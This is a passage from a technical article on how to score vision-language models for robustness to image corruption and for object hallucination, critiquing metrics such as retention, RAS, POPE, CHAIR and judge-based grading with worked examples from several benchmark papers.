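| Falcon2 | 44.1% | 4.0 | 90.9% | 79% | 73.7% |
| Gemma3 | 42.8% | 6.1 | 85.8% | 66% | 75.4% |
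| Monkey-Chat | 41.7% | 5.2 | 87.5% | 69% | 73.9% |
| Emu3-Chat | 35.2% | 4.1 | 88.4% | 60% | 79.6% |

Clean accuracy and drop have a correlation of 0.88. In squared percentage points, the variance of clean accuracy is about 88 and its covariance with perturbed accuracy is about 69. Because drop is clean accuracy minus perturbed accuracy, its covariance with clean accuracy is the difference, about 19. Perturbed accuracy has a correlation of 0.99 with clean accuracy, so the two scores rank the models in almost the same order on this test.

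Retention has a weaker correlation with clean accuracy, at −0.58. Better models still appear to keep a smaller share of their accuracy, but with only 13 models the 95% interval runs from about −0.86 to −0.04. Correcting for guessing reverses the sign, giving a correlation of about +0.5 with four options per question and +0.2 with five. The data therefore do not show that stronger models are proportionally more fragile or more robust.

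Models with similar clean accuracy can still differ in robustness, so testing it can help a buyer choose between them. SAIL-VL and Idefics3 are within 2 points of each other on clean images, but SAIL-VL loses 6.3 points on the robustness test and Idefics3 loses 9.4. SAIL-VL also does better on both versions of retention.

### Answers lost and answers gained

Comparing accuracy before and after a change shows only the net effect. Sui and colleagues also sorted every pair of answers to the clean and corrupted inputs into four groups.

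| | Right when corrupted | Wrong when corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Right when clean** | 39.91% | 12.04% |
| **Wrong when clean** | 4.82% | 43.23% |

Accuracy fell 7.22 points, from 51.95% to 44.73%, but 16.86% of the answers changed between right and wrong. The net loss was less than half that share because newly correct answers offset two fifths of the newly wrong ones.

Retention therefore differs from the share of correct answers that a model keeps. On these totals, retention is 44.73 divided by 51.95, or 86.1%. But only 39.91 of the 51.95 points were still correct after corruption, so the share kept is 76.8%. That share matches the definition of robustness as keeping correct answers, and a designer can compute it whenever the test stores the answer to each question.

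Consistency, the share of answers that stayed the same under corruption, averages 76.2% over the 13 models. About 23.8% of answers therefore changed, including roughly 6.9% that went from one wrong option to another. These figures imply that corruption changed about 23% of the originally right answers and 24% of the originally wrong ones. Accuracy fell because every right answer that changed became wrong, while only about 41% of the wrong answers that changed became right.

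This also helps explain why consistency is essentially uncorrelated with clean accuracy. Weak and strong models changed their answers about equally often, but strong models had more right answers to lose. Falcon2 had the smallest drop in accuracy but the second-lowest consistency, so its drop was small partly because some answers changed from wrong to right and offset the losses.

Sui and colleagues found that originally wrong answers appeared to improve more as corruption grew stronger, which they interpret as instability, not real correction. Their caution is justified because a wrong answer can only stay wrong or become right, so any disturbance will produce some apparent improvement in that group. Likewise, answers that were barely right on the clean image will produce some apparent losses. A designer can estimate how much of this is ordinary instability by applying a change too slight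 to matter, such as a brightness shift of one level, and counting how many answers switch.

### Adding the model's confidence

Sui and colleagues propose a Robustness Alignment Score (RAS), which also takes into account the probabilities that a model gives to the answer options. It starts from the mismatch between confidence and correctness on one question,

$$m=\big|\,\mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}]-p_{\max}\big|$$

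where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the option the model chose. A right answer given with probability 0.9 has a mismatch of 0.1, and a wrong answer given with the same probability has a mismatch of 0.9. The score compares the corrupted image with the clean one:

$$\mathrm{RAS}=-\Delta m-[\Delta m]_+[-\Delta S]_+-[\Delta S]_+[-\Delta m]_+$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change caused by corruption, and $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. $S$ measures how evenly the probability is spread over the options, from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (perfectly even). The second term penalizes a mismatch that grows while the model becomes more certain. The third reduces the credit for a smaller mismatch if the model becomes less certain.

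If a model answers "a mug" with probability 0.9 on the clean kitchen photograph and 0.6 on the blurred one, its accuracy and consistency are unchanged, but the mismatch rises by 0.3. Since the model has also become less certain, the score is −0.3. If it instead answers "a bowl" with probability 0.9 after the blur, the score is about −0.8. In the first case, accuracy alone cannot detect the drop in confidence, which may be an early sign that a slightly stronger blur would change the answer.

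On Bench-C, however, this kind of deterioration was small on average. Among answers that were right both times, the probability of the correct option fell by only 0.019. The average RAS over all pairs was about −0.080, and answers that changed between right and wrong accounted for nearly four fifths of it. Across the 13 models, RAS correlates at 0.97 with the change in accuracy, so it adds little for ranking models. It is more useful for finding individual questions on which a model has become confidently wrong.

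RAS can also be positive when corruption makes a model lose a correct answer. Suppose a model answers correctly on the clean image, giving its answer probability 0.5, and incorrectly on the corrupted one, giving that answer probability 0.3. Its mismatch has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, so its RAS is usually positive. That may be reasonable for a score of calibration (how well confidence matches correctness), but a high RAS does not guarantee that a model kept its right answers.

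Many commercial models do not provide option probabilities. For those, Sui and colleagues ask the same question repeatedly and estimate each option's probability from its share of the replies. On 100 questions with one type of corruption, this gave Qwen3-VL-Plus a RAS of −0.036, compared with −0.037 from its actual probabilities. They warn that probabilities from different model families are not comparable as calibrated confidence, which is a reason not to treat their ranking by RAS as a leaderboard.

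### Accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts

Effective robustness comes from research on image classifiers. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compares accuracy on a standard test set with accuracy on a set of different images. It fits a baseline curve $\beta$ to models that nobody had specially trained for robustness. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which its accuracy on the second set exceeds the value the curve predicts:

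$$\rho=P-\beta(C)$$

The same idea applies to corrupted images, though the right curve may differ. For Bench-C, a straight line fitted to all 13 models predicts a perturbed accuracy of 4.1 points plus 0.78 times clean accuracy. SAIL-VL is 2.2 points above the line and Falcon2 about 1.5 above, while Idefics3 is 1.3 below and Qwen2.5-VL 1.1 below. SAIL-VL ranks first by this measure, although it had neither the smallest drop nor the highest perturbed accuracy.

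These values depend on the other models in the comparison. Adding several very robust models would raise the line and lower the other models' scores. The original method partly avoids this by fitting the curve only to models without special robustness training, but VLM developers rarely publish enough about their training data to show which models qualify.

Effective robustness also can't show whether robustness is independent of clean accuracy. When a designer fits an ordinary least-squares line to all the models, the differences from that line have zero correlation with clean accuracy by construction. The size of those differences is still informative.

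A model with high effective robustness can still be a poor choice. Suppose a training method lowers clean accuracy from 80% to 70% and perturbed accuracy from 60% to 58%. If the curve predicts 50% perturbed accuracy for a model with 70% clean accuracy, the new model is 8 points above the prediction, but it answers fewer questions correctly on both kinds of image. The 2020 paper therefore also reports relative robustness, the change in perturbed accuracy due to the training method, which is −2 points here. Only a few of the classifiers tested had positive values on both measures, and none had large values on both. Sui and colleagues use "relative robustness" to mean retention, so readers have to check which formula a paper uses.

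### Results on documents, charts and science questions

*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests how well 18 systems reason about text in damaged images. OCR (optical character recognition) means reading printed or handwritten text from a picture. The paper's benchmark, OCR-Robust, has 482 questions about documents, receipts, signs and similar material, and 330 about charts, geometry diagrams and tables.

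The researchers began with 18 kinds of image corruption and ran a pilot with six models on 100 questions. They looked for corruptions that lowered accuracy, affected models differently and did more harm at higher strengths. From the results, they chose glass blur, motion blur, elastic distortion, colour shift and snow, each at three strengths. They rejected pixelation, which had lowered accuracy most, because it made characters unrecognisable. Choosing corruptions that affect models differently makes the test efficient, but it also makes differences in robustness look larger than they would under a random set of corruptions.

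For each of the 15 conditions, the researchers divide perturbed accuracy by clean accuracy and cap the ratio at 1, then average the ratios to get average retention. They also report worst-case retention, the lowest perturbed accuracy divided by clean accuracy. On documents, models with higher clean accuracy also tended to be more robust, with correlations of 0.63 for average retention and 0.73 for worst-case retention. On charts and tables, the correlation between clean accuracy and average retention was −0.17.

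One system has a large effect on the second figure. It used a separate program to extract text and passed the text to GPT-5.1, which never saw the image. It answered only 26.4% of the chart and table questions correctly on clean images, but it had the highest average retention, 98.2%. Without this system, the correlation is about +0.1. Clean accuracy therefore helps predict retention on documents but has almost no predictive value on charts and tables.

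Measuring robustness separately can change which model a reader would choose. On clean charts and tables, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 78.2% and Gemini-3-Flash 71.5%. In its worst condition, Qwen fell to about 49%, while Gemini stayed above 61%. Larger models were not always more robust. InternVL3.5-14B had better worst-case retention than the 38-billion-parameter version on both sets.

Cheng and colleagues combine their measures in a Corruption Robustness Index, the cube root of the product of clean accuracy, average retention and worst-case retention. The index is a reasonable overall grade, but it cannot serve as a separate robustness score because its correlation with clean accuracy on documents is above 0.95. GPT-5.2 ranks sixteenth of 18 models on average retention but seventh on the index, largely because its high clean accuracy makes up for its low retention.

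Prompting a model to reason step by step also shows why the score matters, because it can raise clean accuracy while lowering retention. On charts and tables, it raised the clean accuracy of three open models by 5 to 27 points, but Qwen3-VL-8B's worst-case retention fell from 0.632 to 0.594. The model lost a larger share of its clean accuracy on damaged images but was no less accurate on them, since even a 5-point gain in clean accuracy would have raised its accuracy in the worst condition from about 31% to 32%.

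The ten systems tested in *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) read clean text in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, about equally well, so comparing their robustness requires no adjustment for clean accuracy. They scored 91 to 98 on a measure of overlap with the correct text. Blur raised DeepSeek-OCR's error rate from 3.6 to 111.8 character edits per 100 characters, a rate that can exceed 100 when a model adds text that isn't on the page. Unlimited-OCR's error rate rose only from 3.2 to 6.1. Noise barely affected DeepSeek-OCR, so its failure was specific to certain kinds of damage.

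*BRUCE* tested seven models on two sets of chemistry questions and five of them on multiple-choice questions from MathVista. It used blur, low contrast, rotation and cropping at four strengths each, and concludes that high clean accuracy does not reliably predict robustness. Its main score, the Robustness Corruption Index (RCI), averages up to four components, and lower is better:

- the share of clean accuracy lost, $1-P/C$
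- the change in calibration, where the model reports its confidence
- the fall in the variety of answers the model gives
- the rate of newly wrong answers, weighted by type of failure

Its own figures support that conclusion only in part. On the easier chemistry set, the four models with the highest clean accuracy also had the four best RCI values. On MathVista, the correlation between clean accuracy and RCI was −0.98, so the more accurate models were also more robust. Claude Opus 4.7 is the best counterexample to this pattern. It scored about the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash on the clean images of the easier chemistry set (58.5% and 58.0%) but had a much worse RCI (0.348 against 0.195). Some crops removed 80% of the image, so RCI may also count failures where the evidence needed to answer was gone.

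### When the denominator is too small

Dividing by clean accuracy fails when a model gets almost nothing right. On *BRUCE*'s harder chemistry set, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.00% on clean images and 0.82% on altered ones, so the share of accuracy it lost is undefined because the formula divides by zero. *BRUCE* nonetheless reports an RCI of 0.298 for it, which is better than the 0.312 for GPT-4.1, whose accuracy fell only from 21.7% on clean images to 20.8% on altered ones.

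The researchers say they got the zero score again in repeated runs, and they reject a simple implementation error as the cause. But the model averaged 13.6% when they progressively cropped the pictures from one side, which is strange if it could answer none of the questions with the whole picture. A fault in the prompt or in reading its answers remains a plausible explanation.

These ratios are unstable even when clean accuracy is above zero. The paper does not state the size of the set, but all seven clean scores are consistent with 46 questions, which would make each question worth 2.2 points. Qwen2.5-VL-72B would then have answered six questions correctly on clean images. It scored higher on perturbed images, for a retention of 137%. Five of the seven models scored higher on altered images, which reflects the size and difficulty of the set more than the models' robustness.

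Relative corruption error has the same weakness when visual gain is small. On MMMU-Pro, Saxena and colleagues report an average of −6.8% for Qwen3-VL-4B. This figure looks large because it is the half-point rise in accuracy on corrupted images, mentioned earlier, divided by a visual gain of only 7.1 points. If the scores come from 324 questions, the rise is between one and two questions.

The same model loses more than 100% of its visual gain under severe upsampling and severe elastic distortion. Saxena and colleagues call this "truly adversarial" because the model then does worse than with no image. Each change lowered its accuracy by 7.4 points, compared with a visual gain of 7.1. On 324 questions, those are differences of 24 and 23 questions, so the claim depends on a single question. The visual gain would have a standard error of between 1.4 and 4.1 points, depending on how many questions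 the model answered correctly only without the image.

Capping retention at 1, as Cheng and colleagues do, prevents gains in one condition from hiding losses in another. It also biases the average downward, because it removes chance gains but keeps chance losses. If a model with 50% clean accuracy is unaffected by the conditions, but by chance scores 48% in half of them and 52% in the others, its average capped retention is 0.98 instead of 1. Small differences between capped scores near 1 therefore mean little.

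Error ratios have the opposite problem, since they exaggerate small declines in very accurate models. Claude Opus 4.7's output needed 0.78 character edits per 100 characters on clean Devanagari. If a blur added another 0.78, the error rate would double, but a reader would hardly notice the difference.

### Choosing a score for the decision

A buyer who wants to know how many answers will be right needs perturbed accuracy, weighted by how often each condition occurs. Suppose 70% of an office's scans are clean, 20% are slightly blurred and 10% are badly compressed. A model that scores 90%, 78% and 45% on these averages 83.1%, while one that scores 86%, 84% and 80% averages 85.0%. The second is the better purchase despite its lower clean score. This buyer doesn't need to know whether the extra correct answers come from robustness or from general ability.

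If one bad condition could cause serious harm, the buyer should look at the lowest accuracy across realistic conditions and note which condition produced it. Worst-case drop can mislead, since a weak model may have a small drop and still be wrong most of the time. The designer should rerun the worst condition on fresh questions, because the largest of many noisy drops usually overstates the true drop.

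An engineer who wants to know whether a training change made a model more robust should compare the old and new models on the same questions. The most direct measure is the share of originally correct answers that each model keeps when the inputs are perturbed. Perturbed accuracy should rise too. Otherwise, that share may have risen only because the new model got fewer answers right originally.

Absolute drop is the wrong score for testing whether robustness is distinct from clean accuracy, because the drop depends arithmetically on clean accuracy. The share of correct answers kept, or retention corrected for guessing, is better, and the most convincing comparison is between models with nearly equal clean accuracy. Relative corruption error suits the narrower question of how much of the image's contribution survives the damage. A designer should use it only when the visual gain is several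 times its own standard error, and should otherwise report the drop and the visual gain separately.

Consistency is useful for finding unstable answers, even on unlabelled images, but it should be reported with accuracy. Whatever the main score, publishing the four-way table of right and wrong answers for each condition lets readers compute accuracy, the drop in accuracy, retention and the share of correct answers kept.

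## Measuring hallucination on intact images

A false claim about an unaltered image can't be the result of added blur or a covered object. Test designers look for such claims mainly by asking a model yes/no questions about objects that are and are not in the picture, or by letting it describe the picture freely and checking what it wrote. Either kind of test can end up measuring clean accuracy again. The yes/no questions can also end up measuring how readily a model says "yes", and the free descriptions how much it writes.

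### Asking about objects that are not there

POPE, the yes/no benchmark introduced earlier, works in four steps:

1. Take photographs in which people have already labelled the objects.
2. Pick some of the labelled objects and ask whether each is in the image.
3. Pick the same number of objects that are not in the photograph and ask the same question.
4. Count the answers separately for present and absent objects.

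POPE chooses the absent objects in three ways. The random set draws them from all the object types in the collection, the popular set from the most common types, and the adversarial set from the types that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph. For the kitchen counter with the kettle, the question might be about a giraffe in the random set, a person in the popular set and a toaster in the adversarial set. A model that associates toasters with kettles will do worst on the adversarial set.

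The hit rate $H$ is the share of present objects that the model reports, and the false-positive rate $F$ is the share of absent objects that it reports:

$$H=\frac{\text{“yes” replies about present objects}}{\text{questions about present objects}},\qquad F=\frac{\text{“yes” replies about absent objects}}{\text{questions about absent objects}}$$

When half of the questions are about absent objects, accuracy is $(H+1-F)/2$.

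Papers don't always make clear which questions they count in the denominator of a hallucination rate. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 12.6% to 15.9% for five models on 1,000 adversarial questions. One of the models, LLaVA-v1.6-7B, has a rate of 13.4% on those questions but 5.0% on a separate sample of 400. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance. Part of it may come from dividing by all the questions in one case and only by those about absent objects in the other. On a balanced test, where half the questions are about absent objects, dividing by all the questions would halve the rate.

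### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two invented models each answer 100 questions about present objects and 100 about absent ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Present objects it reports | 95 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Absent objects it reports | 25 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Share of all replies that are "yes" | 60% | 40% |

Model A hallucinates five times as many objects as model B, although their accuracy is the same. Model A even scores higher on F1, a common summary score for yes/no tests, at 0.86 against 0.83.

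Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from how willing the observer is to say "yes". Suppose a model forms some strength of evidence for each object, which varies along a bell curve. The curve for present objects has the same width as the one for absent objects but a higher centre. The model says "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold. Its sensitivity is the distance between the two centres, in standard deviations:

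$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

Here $z$ converts a rate into the matching position on a standard bell curve. For model A, $d'$ is $1.645-(-0.674)=2.32$, and for model B it is $0.674-(-1.645)=2.32$. The two models are equally good at telling present objects from absent ones, and only their thresholds differ. If either model moved its threshold to the midpoint between the curves, it would report 88% of present objects and 12% of absent ones, for an accuracy of 88%.

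The fivefold difference still matters to users, because someone who relies on a model to list the objects in a room will get far more invented objects from model A and far more omissions from model B. But model B's low false-positive rate does not mean that it recognizes objects better, and a developer might get the same rate from model A by telling it to say "yes" only when sure.

Resistance to hallucination on a yes/no test therefore depends on the ability to tell present from absent objects, which ordinary accuracy on similar questions also measures, and on the tendency to say "yes", which accuracy may not reflect at all. This tendency makes hallucination resistance separate from accuracy in this test, but in a weaker sense than people usually mean, because it may reflect a habit of answering rather than a difference in what the model detects. Even that separation disappears if a false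 denial also counts as a false claim, because each model then makes 30 false claims in 200 replies and the hallucination rate is one minus accuracy.

Real models can differ just as sharply. In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that two versions of an early VLM, MiniGPT4-Llama2 and MiniGPT4-Vicuna-7B, both scored 54.8% on POPE, so neither could tell present from absent objects much better than chance. The first said "yes" to 88.3% of the questions and the second to 20.2%. If half of the questions were about absent objects and every reply was "yes" or "no", $F$ equals the share of "yes" replies minus accuracy plus one half. The first model then said "yes" to about 83% of the questions about absent objects, and the second to about 15%.

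A change in threshold can also be mistaken for a gain in sensitivity. Liu and colleagues identified parts of each model's network that were more active when it hallucinated, and weakened their output. This cut hallucination on POPE's adversarial set by 40% to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. Turning model A into model B would cut hallucination by 80% with no loss of accuracy, but also no gain in sensitivity. The two published figures could therefore reflect better use of the image or a shift towards answering "no". Reporting the hit rate before and after the change would distinguish these explanations.

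$d'$ depends on the assumption that the two curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, which a designer can't check from a single pair of rates. If a model provides probabilities, the designer can avoid the assumption by using the yes/no decision margin that Lan and colleagues computed. Moving the threshold along that margin gives a hit rate for every false-positive rate, so the designer can compare models at the same false-positive rate.

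### Checking what a model writes freely

Most people do not question a VLM about one object at a time. They ask it to describe a picture, and it chooses what to mention. CHAIR, the measure that Rohrbach and colleagues built for captions, checks such a description in three steps:

1. A program searches the text for words on a list of 80 object types and their synonyms.
2. It compares each object it finds with those that people labelled in the picture or mentioned in their own captions.
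3. It counts the objects that have no match.

Suppose a model writes "A cup and a toaster stand next to a kettle" about the kitchen photograph. The list includes cups and toasters but not kettles, so the program finds two objects. The toaster has no match, so half of the objects it found are unsupported.

Let $M$ be the set of objects a description mentions and $G$ the set of objects in the picture. The share of unsupported objects and the coverage are

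$$\text{Unsupported share}=\frac{|M\setminus G|}{|M|},\qquad \text{Coverage}=\frac{|M\cap G|}{|G|}$$

where $M\setminus G$ contains the objects that the model mentioned but the picture does not show. CHAIR also has a version that counts the share of captions with at least one unsupported object.

AMBER, a 2023 benchmark, reports both coverage and the unsupported share, and has a separate set of yes/no questions. THRONE (Kaul and colleagues, 2024) replaces the word search with language models. For each object type on a list, they check whether the description says the object is present. This helps with sentences such as "there is no toaster on the counter", where a word search would count a toaster as present.

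Coverage matters because a model can avoid unsupported claims by saying very little. If the kitchen photograph shows ten labelled objects and a model mentions only two of them, its unsupported share is 0% and its coverage is 20%. If another model mentions ten objects, eight of which are in the photograph, its unsupported share is 20% and its coverage is 80%. The first model has the better unsupported share, although many users would prefer the second model's description.

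This happens in practice. Yan and colleagues gave models two prompts with the same meaning, "Describe the image." and "Provide a description of the image." The table shows the average reply length and the unsupported share on AMBER's description task.

| Model | Words, first prompt | Unsupported | Words, second prompt | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XXL | 105 | 15.1% | 10 | 3.7% |
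| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 81 | 8.5% | 11 | 3.1% |
| InternLM-XComposer-VL-7B | 56 | 10.9% | 23 | 4.4% |
| Otter | 47 | 10.2% | 63 | 12.8% |

InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XXL appears to hallucinate a quarter as much after a trivial change to the prompt's wording, because its output is a tenth as long. Its ability to recognise objects can't have changed, since the model and the images were the same.

A designer should therefore ask each model for descriptions of several lengths and compare the unsupported shares at equal coverage. A fixed word limit is simpler but less fair, because one model may name five objects in twenty words and another only two. A designer who needs a single number can combine the supported share with coverage, as an F-score does, but should still report both separately.

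Coverage also depends on how thoroughly people labelled the picture. A model that correctly mentions an unlabelled spoon gets no credit, and a program may count the spoon as invented. These measures check only whether objects exist, so a description that puts a red mug to the left of the kettle gets a perfect score even if the mug is white and on the right.

### Hallucination rates that repeat accuracy

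Some hallucination scores add no information beyond accuracy because the benchmark computes one from the other. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,170 questions and then on altered versions that a program had chosen to provoke errors, a technique called fuzzing in software testing. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 0.702 to 0.635, while its hallucination rate rose from 0.298 to 0.365. Each accuracy and its hallucination rate add up to 1.

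The hallucination rate counts a reply as a hallucination if it resembles one of the wrong answers that annotators listed for the question, or if a GPT judge decides that it matches one. Every other reply counts as free of hallucination, whether or not it is correct. On yes/no questions, the only wrong answer is the opposite one, so the rate equals one minus accuracy as long as the model answers "yes" or "no". But 1,270 of the questions are open-ended, and for these "I cannot tell" is neither the right answer nor a listed wrong one.

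Since the reported figures are nonetheless complements, "accuracy" probably means the share of replies that the formula did not flag. If so, a model could raise its accuracy on open-ended questions by always replying "I cannot tell".

Other benchmarks openly equate hallucination with error. *ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) treats every incorrect response as a hallucinated answer. In one task, the model must count the cranes in a picture that contains 18. An answer of 20 is an unsupported claim, but calling it a hallucination tells the reader no more than calling it a counting error.

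If a test makes the model answer every question and counts every wrong answer as an unsupported claim, no scoring formula can separate hallucination from accuracy. The designer has to either include questions about things that are absent and score them separately, or let the model abstain. If the model can abstain, each reply is correct, unsupported or an abstention, so two models with 70% accuracy can have hallucination rates anywhere from 0% to 30%. These rates don't measure whether the abstentions were justified, which matters most when the evidence is missing.

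### Testing the tests

Yan and colleagues borrowed from psychologists, who have long had to check whether their questionnaires measure what they are supposed to. They examined six hallucination tests, using 20 versions of nine open VLMs. Most of these models date from 2023, and today's models may follow instructions better. For each benchmark they made four checks:

- **Test-retest reliability:** the correlation between the models' scores in two runs with different random seeds.
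- **Parallel-forms reliability:** the correlation between scores on the original questions and on reworded ones.
- **Content validity:** the share of sampled items that people judged to be correct and unambiguous.
- **Criterion validity:** the correlation between the automatic scores and people's own judgements of whether the replies contained hallucinations.

AMBER appears twice in the results because the researchers examined its yes/no questions and its descriptions separately. OpenCHAIR extends CHAIR beyond a fixed list of objects. MMHal and GAVIE use a language model to grade free-form answers.

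| Test | Format | Test-retest | Parallel forms | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes/no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER | Yes/no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AMBER | Description | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | Description | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal | Free-form answer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | Free-form answer | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

Yes/no tests agreed well with human judgments and gave almost identical scores when repeated, but rewording the questions changed the models' ranking. Tests with free-form answers were less sensitive to rewording but agreed less with human judgments. Yan and colleagues attribute the weakness of yes/no tests to response bias, a tendency to say "yes" or "no" whatever the question.

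Their rewording was severe, however, because it turned each yes/no question into its negative and so reversed the correct answer. A model that gives the same replies to both versions, either because it always favours "yes" or because it overlooks the word "not", will score 100% minus its original accuracy. MiniGPT4-Llama2 fell from 54.8% to 46.3% on POPE, close to the 45.2% that identical replies would produce, so its result fits both explanations. Qwen-VL-7B shows bias more clearly. It fell from 79.1% to 50.0% and said "yes" to only 2.1% of the negative questions. If it had ignored the negation, it would have scored about 21% and still said "yes" 32.5% of the time, as it did originally.

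Agreement on free-form tests is low partly because CHAIR and OpenCHAIR count only invented objects, while people also noticed wrong colours and positions. Another cause is that the judge in MMHal and GAVIE graded the severity of hallucinations inconsistently. Yes/no tests have a smaller version of this problem, because some models answer correctly and then add a false explanation that isn't scored.

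Yan and colleagues built a benchmark, HQH, to avoid these faults. It has 4,000 free-form questions on objects, attributes and scenes. The judge decides whether the main answer matches the reference, then counts any additional claims that contradict the image. In their own checks, HQH scored 0.998 for test-retest reliability, 0.986 for parallel-forms reliability and 0.956 for agreement with people.

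Counting additional false claims captures errors that accuracy misses. GLM-4V-9B gave a wrong main answer to 32.1% of the questions and GPT-4o to 33.0%. But GLM-4V-9B made twice as many additional false claims, 0.44 per reply against 0.22, so 42.2% of its replies contained an error of either kind, compared with 37.0% for GPT-4o. HQH's rate for main answers, however, is the share that do not match the reference, which is again one minus accuracy, so a reliable and valid benchmark can still fail to separate hallucination resistance from accuracy.

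### Scoring true and false premises separately

*KnowHal* extends the test of present and absent objects to other kinds of questions. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,800 images, each showing a different main subject, and wrote eight questions about each. Four are ordinary questions about what the subject is, its attributes, its relation to other things in the picture, and facts about it from Wikipedia. The other four contain a false premise that the model has to reject, such as an object that is not there or an action that nobody is performing. *KnowHal* calls the two sets positive and negative questions and reports accuracy separately for each.

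| Model | Positive questions | Negative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 86.6% | 49.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-2-Mini | 85.0% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 76.9% | 56.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 73.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.6% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.9% | 40.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 54.1% | 33.3% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 53.5% | 31.2% |

The most useful comparison is between Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. They are about equally accurate on positive questions, but Qwen-VL-Max rejects nearly twice as many false premises. A general tendency to challenge questions would probably have lowered its accuracy on positive questions, so it seems to be better at telling true premises from false ones. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.2, is more like that between models A and B. The newer model answers more of the positive questions but also accepts more of the false premises,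 and these figures don't show whether its ability has changed or only its tendency to accept a question's premise.

Larger models did not always do better. Qwen3-VL's accuracy on positive questions rose from 51.7% in the smallest version tested to 76.9% in the largest, but its accuracy on negative questions rose only from 47.9% to 56.3%. InternVL3.5 rose from 42.2% to 59.7% on positive questions and from 7.2% to 38.2% on negative ones. Its accuracy on negative questions fell from 34.6% with 4 billion parameters to 33.3% with 8 billion and 31.2% with 14 billion, although Li and colleagues describe the gains as consistent. Almost all of its improvement on negative questions came between the smallest version and the 4-billion-parameter one, so choosing a larger model among the middle sizes does not improve resistance to false premises.

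*KnowHal* also divides negative by positive accuracy and subtracts the result from 1 to get a "hallucination proneness score", where lower is better. Like retention, this score makes weak models look better than they are. InternVL3.5-8B gets 38.4%, which is better than Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's 43.0%, although Gemini rejects far more false premises. The two accuracies are more informative than the ratio. A designer who wants to measure claims about the image should also leave out the encyclopedic questions, because a model that recognises a cathedral but gets its date wrong has made a factual error about something the picture doesn't show.

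### Label errors

A hallucination test depends on an accurate record of what each picture shows. Yan and colleagues judged 16% of the POPE items they sampled and 10% of AMBER's yes/no items to be invalid. In the existing description and free-form tests, the invalid share ranged from 12% to 26%. Much of the error came from COCO, a photograph collection that many of these benchmarks reuse and whose labels miss some of the objects pictured.

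Missing labels do more damage to a false-positive rate than to accuracy. If a share $e$ of the supposedly absent objects is really present, the measured rate is

$$F_{\text{measured}}=(1-e)\,F+e\,H$$

If a model has a true false-positive rate of 5% and a hit rate of 90%, and a tenth of the objects labelled absent are actually present, its measured false-positive rate will be 13.5%. That is within the range that Liu and colleagues report for five models on POPE's adversarial set. Some of the answers counted as hallucinations there may be correct reports of objects that the labellers overlooked. Such labelling errors are especially likely to affect the adversarial set, because its questions are about the objects most likely to be in such a picture.

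To correct wrong labels, people should recheck the images, starting with questions where several good models give answers that differ from the label. They should also check a random sample of the other questions. Correcting only the labels that differ from the models' answers can only raise scores, and it leaves in place any errors that the models share with the labellers.

### Saturated tests

When most models make few errors, the remaining differences in their scores may come largely from bad labels. The paper on *ReactBench* argues that POPE and AMBER have become too easy for current models. It therefore uses images edited to break common pairings, for example by removing the wheels from a skateboard, and tests models on the missing part with several kinds of question. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct answered 64.5% of these questions correctly and the newer Qwen3.5-27B only 48.0%, so models still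 have room to improve.

But harder questions can change what a test measures. Fuzzing raised hallucination rates for every model that Zhou, Song and colleagues tested, but it also made the average prompt about 17 times longer and sometimes degraded the image. A model that fails such an item may have lost track of the question, so the results are closer to those of a robustness test. To measure hallucination on intact images, designers should choose absent objects that are harder to rule out, while keeping the prompt short and the picture clear. People should also check the new questions.

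### Errors by the judge

A language model that grades free-form replies makes mistakes. In *KnowHal*, GPT-4o-mini graded most of the replies to negative questions. When people regraded 300 replies from Doubao-Seed-2-Mini, they agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 283. If all 17 disagreements went in the same direction, Doubao-Seed-2-Mini's score on those questions would be off by 5.7 points, which is more than the gap between the two InternVL3.5 models in the table. GPT-4o-mini may also make different mistakes when it grades models that write differently.

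A designer should therefore have people regrade a sample of replies from every model, and record how often the judge catches a real hallucination ($s$) and how often it flags a reply that has none ($f$). If the judge flags a share $q$ of all replies, the corrected rate is

$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

If a judge flags 20% of replies, catches 90% of real hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of sound replies, the corrected rate is 17.6%.

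Researchers disagree about what to ask the judge. Yan and colleagues prefer factual decisions, such as whether two answers match, to a grade for severity. But when Zhou and colleagues compared several scores with human annotations, a single grade from 0 to 10 agreed with people on 80% of replies, while methods that split each reply into claims and checked them one by one agreed on 62% to 64%. They also found that their simple hallucination rate was more likely to count long replies as hallucinated, which made Gemini models look worse than they did under the claim-by-claim methods.

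The two findings may not conflict. Comparing a short answer with a reference is easy, whereas splitting a long reply into claims gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. Yan and colleagues also compared scores across whole models, where errors on single replies partly cancel out. A designer can find out which method works better for a particular benchmark by trying both on the replies that people have regraded.

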